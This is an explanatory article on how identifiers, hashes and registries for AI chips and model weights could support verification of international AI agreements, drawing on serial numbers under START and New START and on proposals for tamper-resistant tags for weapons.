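# Identifiers and registries for AI models and chips in verification and treaty regimes

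## What identifiers and registries do in verification

In international agreements, verification is how each party checks whether the others are complying. Under treaties on missiles and nuclear material, it usually begins with declarations, in which each government reports what restricted items or material it holds and often where it keeps them. To make a declaration checkable, the government can give each item, or each type of item, an identifier, which is a string or mark that refers to it in a record. A registry is a maintained list that links identifiers to facts such as owner, location and status. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, mostly for the specialised chips that train and run large models, and sometimes for the models as well.

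Identifiers make a government's declaration specific enough to be proved false. If a government declares that model X is running on chips 1 to 10,000, the other side strictly learns only that the government is willing to put this on record. But an inspector can now go to the building, count the chips and ask to see number 4,217. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this reason for building verification around declared objects: there is a limited number of them, and each declaration is a concrete claim about the world. Inspectors still have to check whether these are the declared chips, whether model X is running on them, whether anything else is, whether "model X" is still the model that had that name last month, and whether there is a second set of 10,000 chips in another building.

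### Names, numbers and hashes

A car shows most of the distinctions that matter here. Its model name, such as Volkswagen Golf, is a designation because it names a type, which includes millions of cars. The number plate and the chassis number, which the manufacturer stamps into the metal, each refer to one car. The licensing authority's register links these two numbers to each other and to an owner. The numbers differ mainly in their binding, which is whatever keeps an identifier attached to its object and shows if somebody has moved it. Two screws hold the plate on, while moving a chassis number takes cutting and welding and usually leaves traces.

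All of these are nominal identifiers, meaning that someone assigned them and nothing about the car itself determines what they are. The serial numbers on mobile missiles under START, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, were also nominal. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* defines a "unique identifier" as a non-repeating production number that the inspected party had applied. An intrinsic identifier, by contrast, is measured or calculated from the object itself. For a car, it might be the microscopic grain of a casting, which nobody records. Intrinsic identifiers are common for computer files because hashes are easy to compute.

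A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on every computer, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash. There are about 10^77 possible values, so in practice two different files will never share one. Nobody knows a workable way to recover a file from its hash. *Software Heritage*, an archive of public source code, uses hashes to identify everything it stores. As *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) explains, anyone who retrieves a file from the archive can recompute its identifier for free and check that it matches. The identifiers don't depend on a trusted authority to issue them.

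A developer can give inspectors a hash of an AI model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, while keeping the weights themselves secret. If inspectors are later allowed to examine the weights file in a secured facility, they can recompute the hash and check whether it is the same file. The hash doesn't show what the model can do, where it is running or how many copies exist. It also identifies one exact file, while negotiators who talk about "model X" probably mean something looser. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) contrasts hashes with assigned identifiers such as DOIs, the permanent numbers attached to publications and datasets, and observes that assigned identifiers apply at coarser levels that are meaningful to people, such as a project or a release.

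### Three questions for any identifier

Is the identifier genuine? A forged number plate fails here, since the authority never issued that number.

Verifiers need to check that an identifier is on the right object. A thief can copy the plate of another Golf of the same colour and year, which puts a genuine number on the wrong car. A police officer who looks up the number will find a valid entry, and only a comparison with the chassis number will reveal the deception.

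Checking identifiers does not show whether every chip or model has one. Police reading plates on the road will not find an unregistered car kept in a barn, however carefully they look.

Work on AI identifiers has so far given more thought to forged and misplaced IDs than to items that have no ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running session of an AI system, made up of a unique string and attached information such as past incidents. The ID is modelled on the aircraft tail number, which leads to the history of one particular Boeing 747. The paper lists three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, making up an ID and attributing it to a trusted author, and attaching a real ID to a session it does not belong to. The first two concern whether the ID is genuine. Sessions with no ID are not on the list, and Chan and colleagues would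 still let them use online services. That is sensible for a voluntary commercial scheme, but a treaty that limits how much of something a state may have needs a stricter rule, because a state that wants to cheat will leave its extra items unmarked.

### What there is to identify in AI

"Model X on chips 1 to 10,000" compresses several different objects into one sentence, and they behave very differently.

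| Object | What it is | Can someone copy it? | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A processor for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 | No. A factory can make another of the same type | The hardware hardly does; its built-in software, owner and location do |
| Server | A machine holding several chips, often eight | No | Yes. Technicians replace parts, chips included |
| Set of weights | The files that hold a trained model | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost | A given file does not, but developers train further and save new ones |
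| Variant | Weights after fine-tuning (further training for some purpose) or compression (storing the numbers less precisely) | Yes | Each alteration produces a new file, often with similar behaviour |
| Deployed system | Weights together with safeguards, instructions and tools | Yes, for anyone who has all the parts | Often, sometimes with the weights untouched |
| Running instance | One session of a system, roughly one chat with one user | Anyone with access can start another | Constantly, as the session goes on |

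Chips are easier to track than model weights because moving a chip leaves an empty slot and the number of chips is limited. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds model X at its declared location learns nothing about other copies. A hash of the weights doesn't help count them, since every copy has the same hash. For counting, the hash is more like a vehicle's type designation than its chassis number, because it identifies content that any number of files can share.

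A deployed system's public name may not identify the weights it runs on. Chan and colleagues mention that ChatGPT could run on either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Instances are the hardest to pin down, because under their definition a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance.

Even with sound identifiers for the chips and the weights, a declaration that those chips are running that model needs separate evidence. Harack and colleagues call computation fungible because many different pieces of hardware could have produced a given result, and nothing in the result shows which one did. They sketch some ways to tie a model to a chip. One is a log inside the chip that records a fingerprint of every model loaded into its memory and the time it was loaded. Another is a surprise test, in which the inspecting party sends a small puzzle that only a sufficiently powerful chip with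 the declared model already in memory could solve within, say, 50 milliseconds. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a chip that was running a different one would miss the deadline. Sending puzzles to all the declared chips at once would stop one chip from answering for another. The puzzle doesn't exist yet, and Harack and colleagues leave its design to future work.

### Declared and undeclared activity

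*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check the declaration itself, by establishing that the declared computing took place as described and that it complied with the rules. They also have to look for what it leaves out, by establishing that the declared data centres did nothing else and that no other data centres exist. A chip registry is one way to declare ownership in this framework. According to the paper, it makes checking easier but is not strictly necessary.

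The division matters because a violator needs only one way to evade detection. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false registry entry and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site (invented figures), a rational violator would build a hidden site instead of falsifying the registry. The chance of detection under the whole regime would then be about 20%, and better serial numbers would not raise it.

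Nuclear inspection shows that an experienced agency with extra access can be satisfied with everything on a list and still be unable to confirm that the list is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024. In 137 of them, it had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives it access to further information and locations. It concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. This narrower conclusion is not evidence that those states were hiding anything.

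A list of AI chips could probably identify the owners of most of the world's frontier stock. The research group Epoch AI estimated that stock at 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which uses these estimates, much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

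A second, undeclared set of 10,000 chips would be at the limit of what satellites can detect, and would make up about one in 2,000 chips worldwide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

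Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so each chip that inspectors can account for reduces the amount that could be used for something else. This works only if inspectors know how many chips factories have made, and secret production would make their count too low.

### What different rules would need

The simplest rule is a cap on how many AI chips a state or company may hold. It requires a designation of which chip types count and an identifier for each chip, but no identifiers for models. Server numbers help people find equipment in a building, but they are a poor substitute for chip identifiers because technicians can change the chips inside a server. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describe a registry in which owners report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator,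 with an update at every sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), start from the factory instead and would have inspectors compare registry entries with production logs, customs papers and purchase records. Factory records are valuable for verifying a cap because inspectors can use them to find chips that were made but that no owner reported, and then require an explanation of where they went.

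A cap on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The four proposals with such a ceiling in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If training achieves 40% of that, 10,000 chips perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second,

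which comes to about 3 × 10^25 in ninety days. This is well inside the loosest ceiling. The strictest one they would pass in about three days, so inspectors would need a record of what the chips were doing more or less day by day. Here the rule needs identifiers for the chips and for the weights that came out of the run, along with a trustworthy link between the two. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, provides for rerunning declared workloads to confirm that the declarations were accurate. Variants matter as well. A developer could train one model to just under the limit, fine-tune it into another and report only the second run. The model registry that Harack and colleagues describe would therefore list the total compute of a model together with that of all the earlier models that went into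 it.

Under a rule that requires evaluation before deployment, inspectors first need to know that users get the same model the evaluators tested. If the developer changed nothing in between, inspectors can confirm this by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights. Often the developer will have changed something, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. The hashes then differ, and someone has to decide whether the old test results still hold. The safeguards and tools may also have changed while the weights stayed the same, so the rule has to identify the deployed system and its version too. Instance identifiers would mostly help after an incident, in tracing it to the system that caused it. Chips matter because inspectors have to establish which weights actually produce the answers users receive. The name a service returns with its answers is weak evidence of this because,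 as Chan and colleagues note, anyone can send the same string.

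## Serial numbers on missiles under START and New START

START required serial numbers on only one class of weapon, intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. Satellites can count silos because silos don't move, but a mobile launcher, usually a heavy truck, can carry its missile away from its base. An observer who sees a missile at one base on Monday and a missile at another on Friday can't tell whether he has seen one missile or two unless each has a number.

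Each side numbered its own missiles by its own methods and attached no tags to the other's. Many mobile missiles spend their service lives inside launch canisters, the tubes they are carried in and launched from. Under the Annex 6 text published by the U.S. State Department, such a missile needed a number only on its canister if it existed when the two sides signed the treaty. A missile that left the factory later also needed a second number on its first stage, the part that burns first. Its owner had to report the two numbers as a pair and could not change them afterwards.

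Inspectors usually read only the number on the canister. They could read the number on the missile's first stage if it was visible from outside, or if the owner took the missile out of its canister to destroy it. If someone had moved a missile into another canister, the mismatch between the two numbers could therefore go unnoticed for years, until the missile was taken out to be destroyed.

The inspecting party also stationed monitors at the exits of factories under continuous monitoring, and the inspected party had to tell them each new missile's serial number before the missile left. When the data later changed, the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required a notice with the date, the location and, for mobile missiles, the serial number.

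### New START extends the numbers to everything

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, extended the serial number requirement to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. New counting rules probably explain much of this change.

Under START, the two governments counted most launchers as holding a missile, whether they did or not. This way of counting did not require identifying individual missiles. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists some odd results. Silos that the United States had emptied of Peacekeeper missiles still counted as deployed launchers, as did 96 tubes on four submarines that could no longer hold a ballistic missile. In some storage bunkers, one submarine missile counted as deployed and the missile next to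 it did not, because the split depended on the number of launch tubes in the submarine fleet.

New START allowed each side at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate. A missile counted as deployed while it was in or on a deployed launcher, and stopped counting when a crew removed it for maintenance. The totals could therefore change on any day, and the other side needed to know where each missile was to follow them.

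As under START, each side chose how to apply its numbers and how large to make them. The United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers.

### One missile from factory to destruction

A hypothetical Russian missile, number 0853, burns solid fuel, travels in a canister and launches from a truck. The treaty begins to apply to it when it first leaves the factory. Russia has to announce that departure 48 hours in advance, so the United States knows when to look for the missile with satellites. The number is on the first stage, which the canister covers, so Russia has to repeat the number on the canister.

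A canister counts as containing a missile from the time it leaves the plant where workers loaded it until Russia launches the missile or removes it for elimination. Canisters that hold a training model or are on permanent display are exempt. Without this rule, Russia could claim that any surplus canister was empty.

The missile with serial number 0853 now has an entry in the treaty's database. Russia has to send a notice within five days whenever the missile's status changes between deployed and non-deployed.

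| Event | Entry for 0853 afterwards | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the factory for a depot | Non-deployed, at the depot | None, because no limit covers missiles in storage |
| A crew loads it onto a launcher | Deployed, at base A | It adds one to the 700, and its warheads to the 1,550 |
| A crew removes it for maintenance | Non-deployed, at base A | It drops out of both totals, while its empty launcher stays in the 800 |
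| It goes to a repair plant | Non-deployed, at the repair plant | None |
| Russia destroys it | No longer subject to the treaty | None |

The notices include the missile's number, which makes them much more informative than a change in a total. If Russia reported only that base A had one missile fewer, any missile that turned up elsewhere could be the one that left. If it reported that missile 0853 had gone from base A to the repair plant, finding 0853 anywhere else would be suspicious. The State Department's bureau expected the notices and numbers together to show how each side operated and maintained its forces, as well as how many missiles it had.

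The database could still be briefly out of date without anyone breaking a rule, since a notice could arrive days after the event. When Russia destroys missile 0853, it is not allowed to reuse the number, so it would have to explain a canister marked 0853 found at a base the following year.

### Eighteen inspections a year

In an earlier fact sheet, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) gives each side's annual quota as ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections. Type One inspections covered sites with deployed missiles or bombers, with or without non-deployed ones. Type Two inspections covered sites with only non-deployed systems, such as storage depots.

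The main extra task in a Type One inspection was to count warheads. Under START, every deployed missile had counted as carrying the fixed number of warheads assigned to its type, even if it carried fewer. Under New START, the two sides counted the reentry vehicles (the parts that bring warheads back down through the atmosphere) actually on each missile. Inspectors picked a missile and counted what was on its front end. If the hosts said an object there was a decoy or ballast, inspectors had a right to confirm that it wasn't a nuclear-armed reentry vehicle, and the hosts could let them use radiation detectors to do so.

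Inspectors could also count the nuclear weapons on a deployed bomber, but they would normally find none because neither side kept its bombers loaded from day to day. Each deployed bomber still counted as one warhead toward the 1,550 limit.

At sites with only non-deployed systems, inspectors could check the figures for launchers that held no missile. The bureau's list of permitted tasks also includes confirming that the other side had converted or eliminated weapons and closed facilities as it claimed.

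In both types of inspection, the team could read the serial numbers and compare them with the database, except those of missiles inside certain test launchers during Type Two inspections. Inspectors could use the number to identify the missile, and therefore the declaration their count had to match, although the number gave no information about warheads.

Surprise came from the choice of site. After finishing at one base, a team that had announced a second inspection could go straight to another. It could also return to its point of entry and take up to four hours to name the next site. The hosts then had 24 hours to get the team there, which was enough time to tidy up but probably not to rearrange a missile force to match a false database.

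### A sign beside the hatch

The number on a missile was often inaccessible. A crew would have had to lift a missile out of its silo to read the number on its first stage, so New START required a copy of the number on or near the launcher. The inspected party's escort chose where inspectors would stand to read the copy, and the characters had to be large enough to read from there.

For submarines, the inspection rules required a copy of the missile's unique identifier "directly on" the launcher when inspectors had selected that missile for a warhead count. But the launcher is a tube inside the submarine, with a hatch on top. The two sides discussed the problem in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, their joint body for compliance and implementation questions. The Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013) allowed the inspected party to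 write the number on a sign, attach the sign to a stand or cone, and place it next to the hatch.

The statement also covers the temporary shelters that crews put over a launcher before exposing the front of the missile. If the inspected party used a shelter, the number also had to be visible inside it. Otherwise inspectors would have read a number outside and then counted warheads inside, with nothing in view to connect the warheads to that number.

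This is a very weak form of binding. A sailor could swap the sign in seconds, and inspectors could not check it against the first stage many metres below. They had only the crew's claim that the missile under this hatch was a particular entry in the database. The claim was specific enough for a warhead count to contradict it, and the two governments evidently thought that was sufficient. The alternative was to take missiles out of submarines to read their numbers.

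### Why a self-written number was still useful

The inspected party could hardly forge its numbers in the ordinary sense, because it issued them itself. If Russia painted 0853 on a canister, 0853 was a genuine Russian number. Inspectors instead looked for contradictions between the number, the notices and everything else they could observe.

Suppose Russia built one more missile than it declared and kept it at an ordinary base. If the missile had a new number, an inspector could expose it by reading the number once and finding that it wasn't in the database. If Russia instead copied the number of missile 0853, it would have to keep the two missiles apart and prevent inspectors from finding the duplicate at a base where the database didn't list 0853. Each true notice about the real 0853 would make the duplicate harder to explain.

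Without serial numbers, inspectors could only compare totals. An extra missile could stand in for one that was away for repair, and every base they visited would have the right number of missiles on the day. To verify the overall total, they would have to count the missiles at every base at once, which a quota of eighteen visits spread over a year doesn't allow. With serial numbers, inspectors can find contradictions between a reading at one base in March and a reading at another in June.

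Satellites gave each side information that the other side hadn't supplied. Their images presumably weren't sharp enough to make out a number on a canister, but they could show a missile leaving a factory, and analysts could check whether there had been a notice for it. New START prohibited interference with satellites and most concealment from them, but the ban on concealment didn't apply to covering practices at bases for intercontinental missiles or to weather shelters. Each side depended more on inspectors to learn what happened under those covers.

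A government could in principle have kept a false account consistent for years, but its notices would have had to match movements visible from space, and its bases would have had to match the notices whenever inspectors arrived. Serial numbers made this a large and continuous effort, and one mistake might have been enough to reveal the deception. They are an obstacle to cheating only with missiles that pass through declared places.

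If Russia or the United States had built a missile in secret and stored it somewhere that wasn't in the database, it would have had no number, and no notices would have been filed about it. Inspectors would not have gone there, because they could inspect only facilities listed in the database. START's monitors at the factory gate had covered part of this gap by watching missiles leave. New START had no permanent monitors and relied on advance notice and satellites.

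A hidden missile also needs a launcher. With this in mind, the United States explained that the limit of 800 included empty launchers so that neither side could keep a large reserve of them to load quickly. This limit, too, covered only launchers that had been declared or detected.

### How the system ended

New START inspections stopped in 2020, six years before the treaty ended. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) attributes the halt to the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States and Russia agreed on 3 February 2021 to extend the treaty by the five years its text permitted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted inspections further, and according to Outlook India, both countries had to rely largely on their own intelligence.

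President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped sending the required data and notices. Stopping them made the identifiers less useful than the loss of inspections alone would have. An inspector with an up-to-date database can treat a missile in the wrong place as evidence of a violation. Without notices, the last shared database becomes less accurate with every move, and a missile in the wrong place may just have been moved since the last update.

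New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ reports in *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits and that President Donald Trump turned the offer down, while Tuổi Trẻ relays a Russian account in which the United States never replied. If the United States had accepted, each side would have had to judge the other's compliance from outside, without notices or inspections.

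Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast. Under the deal, the two sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a future agreement. If the deal existed, it doesn't seem to have led to a new agreement. On 5 August, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) as saying that Russia and the United States were having no dialogue on the subject.

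Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States wants China in any new agreement. As of December 2026, it had not begun negotiations with Russia or China, and neither Russia nor the United States had a treaty right to read the serial numbers on the other's missiles.

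## Tags that turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged weapons

Serial numbers worked under New START because each side also told the other where every numbered missile was. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), by Steven Fetter and Thomas Garwin, proposes a method that needs much less of this information: making exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and putting one on each permitted weapon. Any weapon without a tag is then illegal, regardless of where it is found or how many others there are.

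New York taxis work in much the same way. The physicist Richard Garwin points out in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (2001) that every licensed yellow cab has a numbered metal medallion on its hood. A police officer who sees a yellow cab without one can tell it is illegal without knowing how many cabs are in the city.

A complete ban on a weapon has the same advantage, since one clear photograph of a banned missile proves a violation. Fetter and Thomas Garwin thought complete bans were unrealistic for many weapons, so they wanted numerical limits to have this advantage too.

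### Three sites on three dates

Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles. Inspectors visit three sites in one year and count 30 missiles at the first in January, 40 at the second in June and 50 at the third in December. The counts add up to 120, but inspectors may have counted some missiles more than once if the owner moved them between sites. The true total could be as low as 50, or far above 120 if the owner refilled the first two sites after the inspectors left. Inspecting every site on the same day would give the true total, but it would also show the other side where all the missiles were at one moment, which is the information it would need for a surprise attack.

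With tags, the dates don't matter, because inspectors check each missile they find and a single one without a valid tag is evidence of a violation.

Fetter and Garwin give an example with 100 untagged missiles hidden in an area where mobile missiles are allowed to operate. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding any particular missile in the part they search. For one missile, the chance of discovery in one inspection is therefore

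0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002,

so it escapes with probability 0.998. If the missiles are spread out independently, the chance that all 100 escape is

0.998^100 ≈ 0.82,

which leaves about an 18% chance of finding at least one. At four inspections a year, there are eight in two years. The chance that all eight find nothing is 0.82^8, or about 0.20, so the inspectors have about an 80% chance of discovering the violation.

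The chance of detection doesn't depend on the number of legal missiles, but it does depend heavily on the number of illegal ones. With ten instead of 100, the chance over two years falls to about 15%. It also depends on the illegal missiles being spread out. If the owner parked all 100 in one spot, eight inspections would have only about an 8% chance of covering it. Fetter and Garwin would probably not worry much about ten illegal missiles, since they say it is generally agreed that a hidden stock must be a sizable fraction of the permitted one to matter militarily.

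Richard Garwin gives a formula for inspectors who pick individual weapons at random. If a fraction F of all the weapons is untagged, the number of checks S needed to find at least one with confidence C is

S = log(1 − C) / log(1 − F).

Under this formula, inspectors need about 22 checks to have 90% confidence of catching a 10% excess. The number is the same for 200 missiles as for 200,000, which makes sampling attractive for AI chips as well. But the formula assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any weapon, and they can't pick one hidden somewhere they don't know about.

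### Making a tag hard to copy

The simplest tag is a number painted on the side of a weapon. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) calculates how likely inspectors are to catch an owner who copies these numbers. In its example, a treaty allows 20,000 tanks, with 400 at each of 50 sites. The owner adds 40 illegal tanks at every site and paints each with the number of a legal tank at another site. Inspectors visit two sites in a week and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks there. They discover the violation only if they read the same number twice, which has about a 1.4% chance of happening. After a year of weekly inspections, the chance is still about 50%.

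If nobody can copy the tags, the illegal tanks have no valid tags. An inspector who picks a tank at random at one of these sites has a 10 in 11 chance of getting a legal one. The chance of picking 40 legal tanks in a row is roughly (10/11)^40, or 0.02, so checking 40 tanks at one site has roughly a 98% chance of exposing the violation.

The comparison somewhat understates how well painted numbers can work, because these inspectors have no list of which number belongs at which site. New START inspectors had such a list, so a single reading was enough to make a number at the wrong base suspicious. A government can therefore use cheap painted numbers if it discloses where its weapons are, but it has to accept tags that its own engineers cannot copy if it wants to keep the locations secret.

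Electronic tags can use secret numbers to prevent copying. In Richard Garwin's version, the inspecting party loads two lists of 100 random numbers onto a chip about the size of a digital wristwatch. An inspector sends a number from the first list, and the chip replies with the matching number from the second. Each pair works only once, so recording the exchange doesn't help anyone build a copy. The weapon's owner will have the chip for years, so the chip also has to erase its lists if somebody opens it.

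Another option is a natural pattern that nobody can reproduce, such as the fibres in a fibreglass missile canister. For a tank, Fetter and Garwin suggest drilling a hole in the turret, recording the roughness of the metal at the bottom and screwing in a cap to protect it. The pattern can be public because knowing it doesn't enable anyone to reproduce it. But inspectors need to bring an instrument right up to the weapon, and each reading takes time.

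Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a U.S. government laboratory, tried identifying weapon components by their ultrasound signatures. According to *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003), the laboratory ran a blind test with five inert training items and was highly confident in the method, though five is a small population to choose from. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research, developed an artificial tag for START. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues) describes it as thousands of microscopic reflective particles at random positions and angles, which inspectors check with an optical reader. START ultimately relied on ordinary serial numbers.

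The inspecting party can also put undisclosed features into a tag, such as an unusual mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic masses) in one small part, or printing flaws that only look accidental. Inspectors would occasionally take a few tags back to a laboratory to check for these features, and a counterfeiter could never be sure of having reproduced them all.

A general may not want a foreign device with undisclosed features on a nuclear missile. Fetter and Garwin suggest supplying twice as many tags as necessary, so that the owner can choose half at random to take apart. This wouldn't rule out every secret feature, but it would rule out explosives, cameras and homing devices.

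### Keeping the tag on the right weapon

Even if nobody can copy a tag, a cheat may be able to relay its signal. If inspectors read tags by radio, a fake tag on an illegal missile could forward their query to a real tag 100 kilometres away and send back the correct reply. Fetter and Garwin call this spoofing and propose including coded time and location information in the reply. Richard Garwin proposed timing the reply as well. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the detour would add about 0.7 milliseconds. He expected the timing to reveal detours as short as about 15 metres.

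A cheat could also move real tags to whichever weapons inspectors were about to see. Removing a tag therefore has to leave obvious evidence, though it doesn't have to be impossible. One suggested tag melts or changes colour in the solvent for its glue. Richard Garwin proposes running a loop of optical fibre through a hole in the weapon, with the tag sending a pulse of light around the loop 100 times a second. If someone cuts the fibre, the tag erases its numbers. For objects without a suitable hole, he proposes a string bag knitted from optical fibre.

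It also matters which part of the weapon has the tag. Fetter and Garwin imagine a tag permanently fixed to the fender of a tank. The owner could unbolt the fender and use it to move one tank after another past inspectors to secret warehouses. A turret is much harder to remove or conceal and makes up more of the tank's value, so a limit on turrets is nearly a limit on tanks. (AI model weights have nothing like a turret, because an owner can copy the whole file.)

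Fetter and Garwin would prefer to tag the missile itself, but a permanent tag would probably interfere with its flight, and inspectors would have to read it through the missile's canister or open the canister. If only the canister is tagged, the owner can put another missile inside. START partly addressed this problem with a second serial number on the missile's first stage. Fetter and Garwin propose sealing the canister and allowing crews to open it only at repair depots where the other side monitors the exits.

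### Checking a weapon without learning its history

A tag that continuously broadcast its position would make counting easy, but it would also help the other side target the weapon. Even a plain serial number can reveal too much. If inspectors keep seeing the same missile at the repair plant, they learn something about its reliability. Fetter and Garwin therefore wanted inspectors to learn only what they needed to judge compliance. For a regional limit, they imagined the owner giving a neutral judge a list of tag numbers. The judge would answer yes or no to questions such as whether tank 1197 is allowed in zone 11. They thought cryptography could replace the judge.

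Richard Garwin later worked out a version of this for warheads, using hashes. The owner keeps a table with one line for each warhead, listing its identity and location, and gives the other side only a hash of each line. The other side picks a line at random, asks to see it, and recomputes the hash to check that the owner hasn't changed the line. The warhead has to stay in place until an inspector arrives. Inspectors can also start from a warhead in front of them and ask for its line. The other side thus has a complete registry but can read only the lines it asks about.

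Garwin thought owners had no reason to worry about giving away the hashes, but this is true only if each line also includes some random data. Otherwise the other side could hash every plausible combination of serial number, place and time until one matched.

### What tags cannot do

Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags have limits. One of their examples is a limit on the number of soldiers in Central Europe, with a thumbprint on an identity card as the tag. An inspector stops a man in uniform who has an automatic weapon and no card, and the inspector's hosts say the man is a customs officer. A better card would not help, because the two sides have not agreed on who counts as a soldier.

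Tags also can't find hidden stockpiles. They do make it risky to bring hidden weapons to declared sites for repair or testing, so a cheat needs secret facilities for this work too, and more people know about the violation. Even with perfect tags, a numerical limit remains weaker than a complete ban because it lets troops train openly with the weapon, which a ban would prevent. Tank crews can train for years on tagged tanks and then use untagged ones when a war starts.

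The most serious weakness in the original argument is that inspectors would be unlikely to find an untagged missile, the decisive proof of cheating that makes tags attractive. Fetter and Garwin accept this, because a government with an untagged missile on a base will find an excuse to delay or refuse an inspection there. Refusing would do it much less damage than being caught with the missile. Tags might even make things worse, by leading other countries to treat a missing tag as the only convincing proof of cheating. Fetter and Garwin expect the evidence to be more ambiguous, such as refused inspections, signs of tampering or missiles leaving a base just before inspectors arrive. Tags would still make cheating more difficult.

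### The Buddy Tag

In the early 1990s, Sandia worked on a tag that isn't attached to the weapon. In *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (1991), Sabina Jordan explains that owners might object to ordinary tags because they could interfere with a missile or help an enemy target it, and because attaching and reading them means giving foreigners direct access to the missile. Each country receives one Buddy Tag, a box roughly the size of a briefcase, for every missile it is allowed, and keeps it somewhere on the same site as the missile.

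When the inspecting party announces an inspection, nobody may move missiles or tags into or out of the site. Inspectors then count the missiles and tags and check that the tags are genuine. They also read a motion sensor in each tag, which shows whether anyone has moved the tag since the announcement.

Suppose a treaty allows 50 missiles and a country has 60, with 30 at each of two sites. It has only 50 tags, so however it divides them, at least one site will have fewer tags than missiles. Once inspectors have named a site to inspect, the country can't bring in tags from the other site without the sensors recording it. Tags aren't assigned to particular missiles, so inspectors can't use them to track individual missiles over the years.

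Jordan's team tested the motion sensor, which has to detect someone carefully moving the tag without being triggered by a passing truck. In the laboratory, it could detect an acceleration of 10 millionths of gravity, which would move an object about 18 centimetres from rest in one minute. For background noise, the team recorded a 60,000-pound truck going over a speed bump four feet from the sensor and a locomotive passing twelve feet away at 45 miles an hour. After filtering, the signal from the tiny acceleration stood out clearly from both. Neither military aircraft flying overhead nor recorded earthquake data had much effect.

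Jordan believed that no government could move a tag gently enough to avoid detection. His belief was untested, because Sandia had not yet built a complete tag or asked anyone to try to defeat one.

Sandia returned to the idea with Princeton University in the 2010s, this time for warheads. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) describe a prototype with a small commercial computer, a battery life of more than a day and a red light to show illicit movement. It was meant to raise an alarm if moved more than a metre and stay quiet if moved less than 75 centimetres, thresholds that they admit were somewhat arbitrary. Engineers who reviewed the project warned that someone might fool the sensor by moving the tag a little, rotating it and moving it again, unless the sensor also measured rotation. The prototype had not yet undergone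 a vulnerability analysis. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* covers a later motion detector, which its developers tested indoors and outdoors.

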